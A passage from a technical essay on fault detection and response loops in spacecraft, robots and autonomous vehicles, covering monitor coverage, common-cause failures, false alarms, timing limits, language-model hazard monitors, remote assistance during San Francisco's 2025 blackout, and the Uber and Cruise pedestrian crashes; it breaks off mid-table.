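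If the probe's computer fails during the manoeuvre to enter orbit, it takes so long to restart that the probe loses control and misses its chance. Failures during this short manoeuvre are ten times less likely than failures during the cruise, but they add more to the risk of losing the mission, about 10 in a million compared with 6. A second computer that could take over within seconds would reduce this risk, but a better detector would not.

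### What the monitor can cover

Coverage has to be measured against a goal. A jammed camera matters if the goal is to return pictures, but not if it is to keep the spacecraft alive. Coverage should also weight each kind of failure by how likely it is. If a monitor can detect nine out of ten kinds of failure, but the tenth kind accounts for half of all failures, its coverage is 50%, not 90%.

On the imaginary probe, one in ten propellant leaks during the cruise is undetectable, because a leak near the tanks may hardly turn the spacecraft and both relevant detectors depend on its motion or thruster use. Johnson and colleagues count such failures against the system as a whole, not against the loop. This is fair to the loop's designers but can make the result look better than it is. The loop that detects unbalanced thruster commands removes 94% of the risk it covers, but only 86% once the undetectable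 leaks are included. Tightening its threshold would not close that gap, but a pressure sensor in the tank might.

A loop's effectiveness is also a poor measure of its value. The probe's most effective loop, at 97%, handles slow temperature problems. The attitude control loop is slightly less effective, at 95%, but prevents about 35 times as much risk because attitude failures are far more common.

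Repeating these calculations for every way a part can fail would be unmanageable. The Space Launch System team reduced its 16,000 failure modes to 1,300 scenarios by grouping them by the effects that detectors and responses must handle. Each scenario also specifies the flight phase and the rocket's configuration, since these can change both the damage and the time available. The team merged similar scenarios into just over 100 cases, analysing the effects of each flight phase separately and then combining the results.

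### When multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the stage probabilities is valid only if each one describes the failures that reach that stage. Teams often test the stages separately, and a shared cause of failure can then make the product badly wrong. Suppose a satellite's spare thrusters work in 95% of tests on healthy hardware. If a fifth of real faults come from a power supply that also feeds the spares, the spares will work in only 76% of real faults (0.8 × 0.95). The loop's overall chance of success then falls from 0.77 to 0.62.

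Multiplying separately measured detection and diagnosis rates can also underestimate the loop's reliability. If faults that are hard to detect are also hard to diagnose, the faults that trigger an alarm will be easier to diagnose than average.

The assumption of independence is most harmful when applied to backups. Two independent monitors that each miss 2% of failures would both miss only 0.04%. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same software bug, both will miss about 0.23%, nearly six times as many. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines as the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause. On the probe, a bug in software that runs on both computers would still be present after a switch to the spare, so Johnson and colleagues add a restart to the list of responses.

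ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), allows car designers to split a strict safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a less strict level, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. For example, two cameras that fog up at the same time would be a poor choice for such a split.

### Monitors as new sources of failure

A broken monitor, or a working one that misreads noise, may trigger a response to a failure that doesn't exist. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat false alarms as failure scenarios that the monitor adds to the system.

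Suppose a failure that would end the mission occurs in 1 mission in 1,000, and the loop stops it 77% of the time. The loop then saves 0.77 missions per 1,000. If it also raises a false alarm in 1 mission in 100, and 1 in 20 of those alarms ends the mission, it loses 0.5 missions per 1,000, for a net gain of 0.27. If false alarms were twice as common, the loop would lose more missions than it saved.

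The problem grows with the number of monitors. A rocket can abort only once, so the first alarm decides the outcome, whether or not it is right. With ten independent triggers that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of aborting a healthy flight is about 1%. The Space Launch System team compared abort triggers with and without software that screens out faulty sensors. Some of the screening methods proved highly valuable and others less so, which gave the team a basis for choosing which to include. (The worked example of the planetary probe leaves false alarms out of its totals, so its figures overstate the net benefit.)

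*AutoAgent0* (2026) measured the tradeoff between safety and progress in simulated driving. A learned driving model completed 63.4% of its routes on its own, with 0.445 collisions per route. Adding a rule-based checker that rejected unsafe paths and braked instead reduced collisions to 0.095 per route, but completion fell to 60.0% because braking does not get a car past an obstacle. When the system could also plan a way out, such as reversing or steering around the blockage, it completed 83.4% of its routes. Collisions rose to 0.145 per route, still well below the rate without the checker.

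### The time limit

Even a loop that makes every decision correctly can finish too late. The basic rule is:

detection time + diagnosis time + decision time + response time < time to criticality

The time to criticality depends on the failure. Johnson and colleagues note that electrical failures can bring down a system within milliseconds, while a loss of thermal protection may take hours, days or weeks. People on the ground can therefore handle the probe's temperature problems, but only automatic protection could respond to a short circuit in time.

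Both the loop time and the time to criticality vary, so comparing their averages isn't enough. Suppose the loop takes 1.0 second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, and the time to criticality averages 1.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the loop will finish too late about 8% of the time, despite an average margin of half a second. That 8% belongs in the response stage of the probability chain.

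Road-vehicle engineers call the limit the fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Because the interval is a minimum, the worst situation sets the limit. A steering fault may be harmless in a car park, but the loop has to be fast enough for a motorway bend.

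The limit is inexact in practice because engineers can record when a fault begins but usually rely on judgement to decide when the hazardous event starts. They also have to divide the interval among the stages, and *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) argues that the standard gives very little guidance on how to do this.

A car gives a simple example. It is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its main vision software freezes, and a stationary lorry is 60 metres ahead. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs this distance to stop:

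20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

That leaves 26.7 metres, which the car covers in about 1.3 seconds. Detection, diagnosis and decision must fit into that time, along with the delay before the brakes take hold. If the detector needs 0.3 seconds to confirm the fault and the brakes need another 0.3 to build pressure, about 0.7 seconds remain for diagnosis and decision.

The basic rule needs care here because braking slows the car and so delays its arrival at the lorry. The crash may therefore be avoidable even though a full stop takes 3.3 seconds and the car would hit the lorry after 3 seconds at constant speed. For a response like this, the useful deadline is the last moment at which it can begin and still prevent the crash, which depends heavily on speed and grip.

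| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Time left at 60 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 19 m | 2.8 s |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 33 m | 1.3 s |
| 20 m/s, wet road | 4 m/s² | 50 m | 0.5 s |
| 25 m/s | 6 m/s² | 52 m | 0.3 s |
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 75 m | already too late |

A response that misses the deadline can still reduce the harm. If the car in the second row starts braking after 2 seconds, it will hit the lorry at about 13 metres per second instead of 20, with about 40% of the kinetic energy. An analyst who counts only prevented crashes would record this response as a failure.

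### Acting before the reasoning is finished

Large language models can interpret situations that no engineer listed in advance, but they are slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a robot spends on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis should prevent. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a small robot with modest onboard computing took 6 to 51 seconds to classify an anomaly, and when the delay was long, the answer typically arrived after the robot had acted.

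In a two-speed design, a fast monitor raises an alarm and the system immediately makes a cautious move, while a slower process determines what is happening. *VLA-Corrector* (2026), for example, describes a robot monitor that takes about 27 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond control period and met its deadline in all 500 measured steps.

The cautious move can also give the system more time to decide. If the car in the example brakes at half force as soon as the alarm sounds, full braking can wait until 3.7 seconds after the alarm instead of 1.3. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has lost some speed but can carry on.

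Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built this idea into a system called AESOP, which later work has extended and used for comparison. They tested it mainly on delivery drones:

1. Before the flight, a small language model converts descriptions of normal scenes into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the drone stores them.
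2. During the flight, an object detector describes the current scene and the small model converts the description in the same way. If nothing in the store is similar enough, the drone raises an alarm.
3. The planner maintains a route to the destination and also routes to recovery regions, such as an open field or a car park.
4. After an alarm, a large language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which recovery region to use. Meanwhile the drone flies the opening part of the recovery routes.
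5. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its delivery or flies to the chosen region.

The planner makes the fourth step possible by requiring every recovery route to begin with the same commands. If *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the commands for any two recovery routes, and *K* is the longest time the large model may take, then:

*u*ᵢ(*t* + *k*) = *u*ⱼ(*t* + *k*) for *k* = 0, …, *K*

The drone can therefore set off before its landing place is chosen. In practice it usually slows down, although no rule requires it to, because a slower drone can still reach either landing place. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will reach the chosen region within its planning horizon if the model of its motion is accurate, at least one recovery route exists at the start and the answer arrives within *K*.

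### What AESOP achieved

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery region that the language model chose when its planner prepared recovery routes in advance and allowed for the model's delay. A planner that prepared routes but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning a recovery only after the danger was identified succeeded in 15%.

The 100% figure measures only whether the drone could carry out the decision, not whether the decision was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of anomalies, GPT-4 judged correctly in 90% of cases whether an aircraft needed to abandon its plan, but only when it reasoned step by step. It missed 11% of the dangerous anomalies.

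Those two results are hard to combine. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer and planned 4 seconds ahead. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models from the drone's computer, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 19 seconds on average. They flew the real drone with the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about 3 seconds. The fast detector and its object recognition together took 0.05 seconds. In one flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned.

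A late answer would void the guarantee, and Sinha and colleagues did not specify what the drone should do then. Later systems use a default. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a study of scheduling computing tasks for vehicles, measured an average delay of 3.0 seconds per model call. It recommends keeping the last accepted settings, or using a simple preset rule, until a new answer arrives. An answer can also be out of date by the time it is used. In *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), a fast supervisor checks at every step whether the slow model's forecast still fits the situation. If it doesn't, the car takes a fallback action that the system has already verified.

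### Moving the slow reasoning earlier

Another way to save time is to do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a successor to AESOP that takes this approach. While a drone is flying normally, one model looks for possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds, and another lists the kinds of danger to expect, such as fire or people nearby, which takes 4 to 16 seconds. The drone stores the results, so after an alarm it needs 0.011 seconds to check a location against the list and 1.28 seconds on average to plan a safe route.

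Preparing in advance did not make the judgements worse. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of the stored check reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in recognising dangerous scenes, compared with 0.64 to 0.87 for large models that judged each scene on the spot. Two other versions, with different embedding models, scored only 0.66 and 0.73, so the choice of embedding model matters a great deal. Stored landing places can also go out of date, for example if people walk onto a roof. And 1.28 seconds would still use up almost the entire margin of the car in the braking example.

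*Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes a robot that does its slow reasoning after a disturbance. A vision-language model identifies the cause, and the robot stores it so that its fast monitor can recognise the same danger next time without repeating the slow reasoning. This doesn't help the robot the first time it encounters a danger.

Newer models have not removed the need for these designs. *AutoAgent0* replayed 20 driving situations and found that, even with little reasoning, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 4.4 seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre and Claude Opus 5 took 4.7. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 88 metres in 4.4 seconds.

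The same study also tested an adapted version of AESOP, which did less well than in the original drone experiments. On a subset of 160 routes, it lowered the driving model's success rate from 63.8% to 48.8%. Giving it a wider choice of manoeuvres brought the rate back to 61.3%, while the full *AutoAgent0* system reached 83.8%. However, a competing team made the adaptation, and each route was driven only once. AESOP probably did poorly because it interrupted so often. It was designed for a reliable system that rarely meets anything strange, where occasional cautious manoeuvres do little harm, but these routes were full of difficult situations.

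A ship in open water usually has more time to react than a car. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes an autonomous vessel with a fast detector that starts a fallback manoeuvre. The manoeuvre keeps the vessel safe and its behaviour easy for others to understand until a person takes control. In a small test with artificially edited images, the detector caught every hazard and raised false alarms on about 4% of normal images.

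## Dividing the stages between people and machines

Many fault management loops eventually pass a problem to a person. Engineers on Earth diagnosed the problem with Psyche's valve, and the autonomous vessel's fallback manoeuvre lasts until someone takes control. Handing over works only if the person can see what is wrong and has time to act. Both depend on which stages the machine has already handled.

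### Autonomy stage by stage

Autonomy is often described on a single scale, such as Sheridan and Verplank's influential ten-level scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides the work into four stages, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A single number would not be enough to describe Psyche's recovery, for example.

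| Stage | Place in the fault management loop | Who did it on Psyche |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Reading the sensors | The probe |
| Information analysis | Detection and diagnosis | The probe detected the pressure drop, and engineers looked for the cause |
| Decision | Choosing a response | The probe shut off the thrusters by a preset rule, and engineers chose the backup line |
| Action | Carrying out the response | The probe, in the second case on commands from Earth |

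The model puts detection and diagnosis in the same stage, but a machine can be much better at one than the other, as the robot monitor MIND was. A designer might reasonably automate detection and leave diagnosis to a person.

Parasuraman and colleagues choose a level of automation for each stage by looking first at its effect on people: their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This order makes sense if people are the backup, because automation that usually works can still leave its operator unable to step in when it fails.

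### Three ways to share the work

If the machine detects a problem and a person diagnoses it, the person needs the readings from before and after the alarm, and a record of what the machine has done since, because its response may have changed the readings. The person can take as long as the system can remain in its safe state, which for Psyche was over ten weeks. Air traffic controllers can't pause, because the aircraft keep flying. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a study for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, describes a control centre where a yellow cross appears over the radar picture if it freezes. The controllers then know that the picture is out of date, but they still have to keep the aircraft apart without a current one.

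In another arrangement, the machine proposes a response and a person approves it. The person should see any evidence against the proposal and know what the machine will do if they don't answer. They have only the time left over after the machine's detection and response. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary lorry, that was about 0.7 seconds, which is too short to read a question and check the answer. A car that has already stopped at a traffic light that isn't working can wait longer, but it may be holding up everyone behind it.

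The machine can also act alone and have a person review the result afterwards. The reviewer needs to know what triggered the response, what the machine did and whether the lost function came back. The reviewer must finish before the same trigger could occur again, so review suits frequent, reversible responses such as restarting a computer and is little use for a rocket abort, which can't be undone.

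Cars with conditional automation don't fit neatly into any of these arrangements. The driver may look away while the car drives itself, but must take over when the car requests it. The request alerts the driver to a problem, but the driver still has to look up, work out what it is and choose a response. At 30 metres per second, the car must recognise a problem 300 metres away to give ten seconds' notice. If a problem appears closer than that, the car needs a response of its own. A safety driver, like the one in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, has an even harder job because the car may not request a takeover at all.

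### How well people notice failures

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review published by the research organisation MITRE, collects decades of experiments on this question. In one from 1968, Vreuls and colleagues made the autopilot fail while pilots flew final approaches in a simulator. The pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot drifted off slowly, but 39 of 216, or 18%, when it stopped controlling the aircraft with no drift to reveal the failure.

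Without a caution light, the pilots took an average of 7.2 seconds to notice a drift and 15.7 seconds to notice a silent failure. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers about 1.1 kilometres in 15.7 seconds. With a caution light, the pilots missed fewer faults. Some pilots also misdiagnosed the fault, and blamed the wrong axis of control, disconnected the wrong one or switched off the whole autopilot.

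People respond much faster when a failure is obvious. In a 1997 study, Beringer and Harris gave 24 pilots several kinds of malfunction. The pilots responded to a sudden roll of the aircraft in 1.1 to 4.9 seconds, but took from 12.7 seconds to more than four minutes to respond when the instrument showing the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly.

Researchers disagree about whether people notice failures better when they are steering or only watching. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility. Every failure the pilots missed was on an axis they were controlling by hand rather than one the autopilot controlled. But in a series of simpler tracking tasks, Wickens and Kessel repeatedly found that people who steered detected failures faster and more accurately than people who watched. Gawron finds Rouse's 1981 explanation plausible: steering helps when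 the feel of the controls gives useful clues and the person has attention to spare, but in a difficult landing it may use up the attention needed to notice the failure.

Doing a task by hand also helped people detect malfunctions in an experiment that Parasuraman and others summarized in 1996. While doing two other jobs, people either handled an engine-status task themselves or monitored a machine that did it. They detected 70% of the engine malfunctions when doing the task themselves and less than 40% when monitoring. Pilots did somewhat better at monitoring but still detected less than 60%. In a related experiment, the more reliable the automation was, the less often people noticed its failures.

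Many of these studies are small, and their displays are decades old, so the percentages will not apply to a modern cockpit or car. Participants also encountered far more failures than they would in ordinary work, which probably made them more alert than real operators.

Reliable equipment can also leave people without practice in handling failures. Shorrock and Straeter drew on interviews with 30 air traffic staff. At one centre, new controllers were told that a total loss of radar was impossible, so they had no training for it. At another, staff considered it unlikely but possible, and at a third it had happened frequently until a newer system arrived. When one centre lost 60 communication lines for six to eight hours, controllers found they did not have the airports' telephone numbers, because they had always used speed-dial buttons.

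Giving the person a monitor doesn't fully solve the problem. Shorrock and Straeter cite Wickens's calculation that automating one function usually adds at least three things to watch: the function itself, the device that performs it and the indicator that shows whether the device is working properly.

### Alarm floods and over-reliance

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than a person can handle them. It often begins with a single fault. Suppose a power supply feeds 40 devices and each device raises its own alarm when the supply fails. An operator who needs 15 seconds to read each alarm will take ten minutes to read them all, and the one that identifies the supply may come last. Diagnosis software can help by recognising the 40 alarms as a pattern that one fault produces.

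People also tend to deal with problems one at a time, so a second fault can keep spreading while they work on the first. Gawron describes a study by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances in a ship's systems, some of them false alarms. When there were false alarms, the students checked the systems more often but took longer to solve the problems, partly because they finished one before starting the next.

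In a follow-up with 30 students, some had a system that diagnosed the problem automatically, while others had to enter values from the affected parts before they received a diagnosis. Both systems gave the same advice, yet students with the automatic version took more incorrect actions. After the researchers removed the aids, the students who had entered values also approached problems more methodically. These results suggest that a person asked to approve a recommendation may add little if they see only the finished recommendation. Making people check some of the evidence first could help, but it takes time that a busy operator may not have.

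### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can send questions to remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer requests without continuously watching any car, and that a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A signal takes a median of 150 to 250 milliseconds to travel one way, depending on where the assistant is. This doesn't include the time a request waits for a free assistant.

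*Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first public account, says that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car that requests confirmation waits until an assistant replies.

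The city's version is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the transport agency and the emergency services. Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
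| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or bring them back |
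| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of robotaxi problems |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, and that the cars may not always have needed help.

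SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. SFMTA believes its records undercount the incidents because staff were too busy to write everything down, but it also says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

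At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also proved too optimistic.

### Critics and changes

The cars generally recognised the dark signals and most crossed the intersections, but the approval step failed. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

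The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was more critical of the design. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suspects that the industry has poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which would make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also doubts that a car has reached a minimal risk condition if it is waiting in an active lane where a human driver would not wait. On this view, such a car arguably belongs in the conditional category, because it still depends on a person to finish the response.

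In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman want companies to be required to get more permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars that receive this information no longer need to ask about each dark light, a manager told the city (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told the city that it had created a system to prioritize urgent problems. These changes address the right part of the process, but only another large outage or a realistic drill would show how well they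 work.

Outsiders still can't reconstruct the delays. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo was withholding the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later. At the March hearing, the company would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. All seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey refused to say how often people assist their cars, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

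The same investigation found a case of a car relying too much on a person. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although the companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A quick answer is therefore not enough if the assistant is wrong and the car doesn't catch the mistake.

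California updated its rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must respond to emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes of being told. Companies must also report immobilised cars, including whether several were stuck at once, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The 30-second limit protects firefighters from long holds, but it doesn't cover requests sent by the cars themselves.

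### How a small shortage becomes a long wait

Suppose 100 assistants can each answer 2 requests a minute, or 200 in total, and a blackout raises demand to 250 a minute. The assistants are still answering four requests out of five, but the backlog grows by 50 a minute:

backlog after *t* minutes = (250 − 200) × *t*

If assistants answer requests in order, the wait for a new one is the backlog divided by 200.

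| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 100 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 500 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1,000 | 5 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 2,750 | about 14 minutes |

After 20 minutes, the waiting requests amount to 5 minutes' work for the whole team, but clearing them takes longer because new ones keep arriving. Even if demand drops to 150 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 50 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

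These numbers are invented and assume a very large fleet. A waiting car has only one open request, so the backlog can't exceed the number of cars, which in San Francisco was at most 829. Real queues can grow faster than this one, because a car stuck at a junction blocks others, which may then need help too.

The company could stop the backlog growing by adding 25 assistants or having the cars send 20% fewer requests. Extra staff may take an hour to reach their desks, whereas a message to the fleet could cut requests within minutes. The company could also put urgent requests first. If a tenth of all requests, 25 a minute, come from cars blocking an ambulance or a bus, assistants can answer those almost immediately, but the total backlog still grows just as fast and the other cars wait longer.

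### When many machines need help at once

A company that plans its staffing around ordinary days will underestimate such a surge. If 3,000 cars each need help once an hour, at unrelated times, they make 50 requests a minute, and random variation would rarely take the number above 75. A blackout that leads 800 of those cars to ask within the same five minutes would add 160 requests a minute. This is a common-cause failure, like those that disable redundant parts together, except that the shared backup here is a group of people.

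The assistance service therefore needs its own fault management loop. A monitor should track how many requests are waiting across the whole fleet, since each car can detect only that its own answer is late. In the example, the wait passes 30 seconds after two minutes, whereas Waymo suspended its ride service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Someone also needs the authority to reduce or stop the ride service early, because once the streets are jammed, even a car with a good fallback plan may be unable to reach a parking place.

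One person can answer the same question for hundreds of cars, as Waymo's blackout marking now allows. This removes the queue, but a single wrong answer would affect every car in the region. Limiting the answer to a small area and a short period, and trying it on a few cars first, would reduce that risk. Each car should still be able to reject the answer if its own sensors contradict it.

Fleets can get stuck for reasons other than dark traffic lights. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). On July 4, Waymo cars ran out of charge and again blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all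 4,488 of its vehicles over different problems, including failures to stay stopped for police hand signals.

A larger disaster could also cut the cars off from their assistants. Smith notes that if the blackout had brought down all wireless communication, the cars could have received no help. A car therefore needs a time limit for every question it sends and a safe action to take when no answer arrives, preferably one that gets it out of the traffic lane. Passengers also need a way out that doesn't depend on the same overloaded help line. In Wuhan, a passenger stranded in the middle of a ring road told City News Service that calls to the number on the car's screen were repeatedly cut off while trucks sped past on both sides.

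## Road failures traced through the loop

Accident reports and recall filings sometimes contain enough detail to trace a failure through the loop. This section traces three such failures on US roads: an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged one in 2023, and Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. In each case the car misperceived or misjudged a hazard on the road, so the stages below cover both the hazard and the car's error.

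| Case | Detected | Concluded | Done | Change that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | An object, 5.6 seconds before impact | A vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown | No hard braking | Remembering the object's movement when its label changed |
| Cruise | An impact | A side collision | Pulled over | Staying still until a person had checked |
| Waymo | Signs and cones, but not reliably | The lane was open, or other hazards mattered more | Drove into the closed lane | Keeping the cars off freeways |

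### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 metres per second), with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software recorded.

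| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
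| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, when she was over 100 metres away. The software then tried to predict her path from her past positions and from a goal typical of the class it had assigned her, such as following the lane if it had classified her as a vehicle. But whenever the classification changed, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object, so a person walking steadily across the road could repeatedly appear to be standing still. The software also did not allow for the possibility that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber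 trained its operators to watch for this.

The changing labels were an anomaly. A cross-check could have counted the changes and slowed the car when they became frequent, without identifying the object. But such a check might have raised many false alarms, which already concerned Uber.

That concern explains the delay in braking. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator. The delay reduced unnecessary responses, as a persistence check on a noisy residual does, but here it used up 1.0 of the remaining 1.2 seconds.

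Another rule then prevented the software from braking hard to soften the impact. If even the maximum permitted braking could not avoid the crash, the software slowed the car only gradually. Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little unless Uber had also changed this rule.

Even changing both rules might not have been enough. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because its braking could build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber dropped both rules and let braking build up four times as fast. The same calculation with those settings gives an impact speed of about 22 mph.

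Changes earlier in the chain would have given the system more time. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's past positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the crash. But Uber had by then spent months working on the software with this crash in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar case.

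The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its system switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

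The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

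### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
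|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side collision |
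| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

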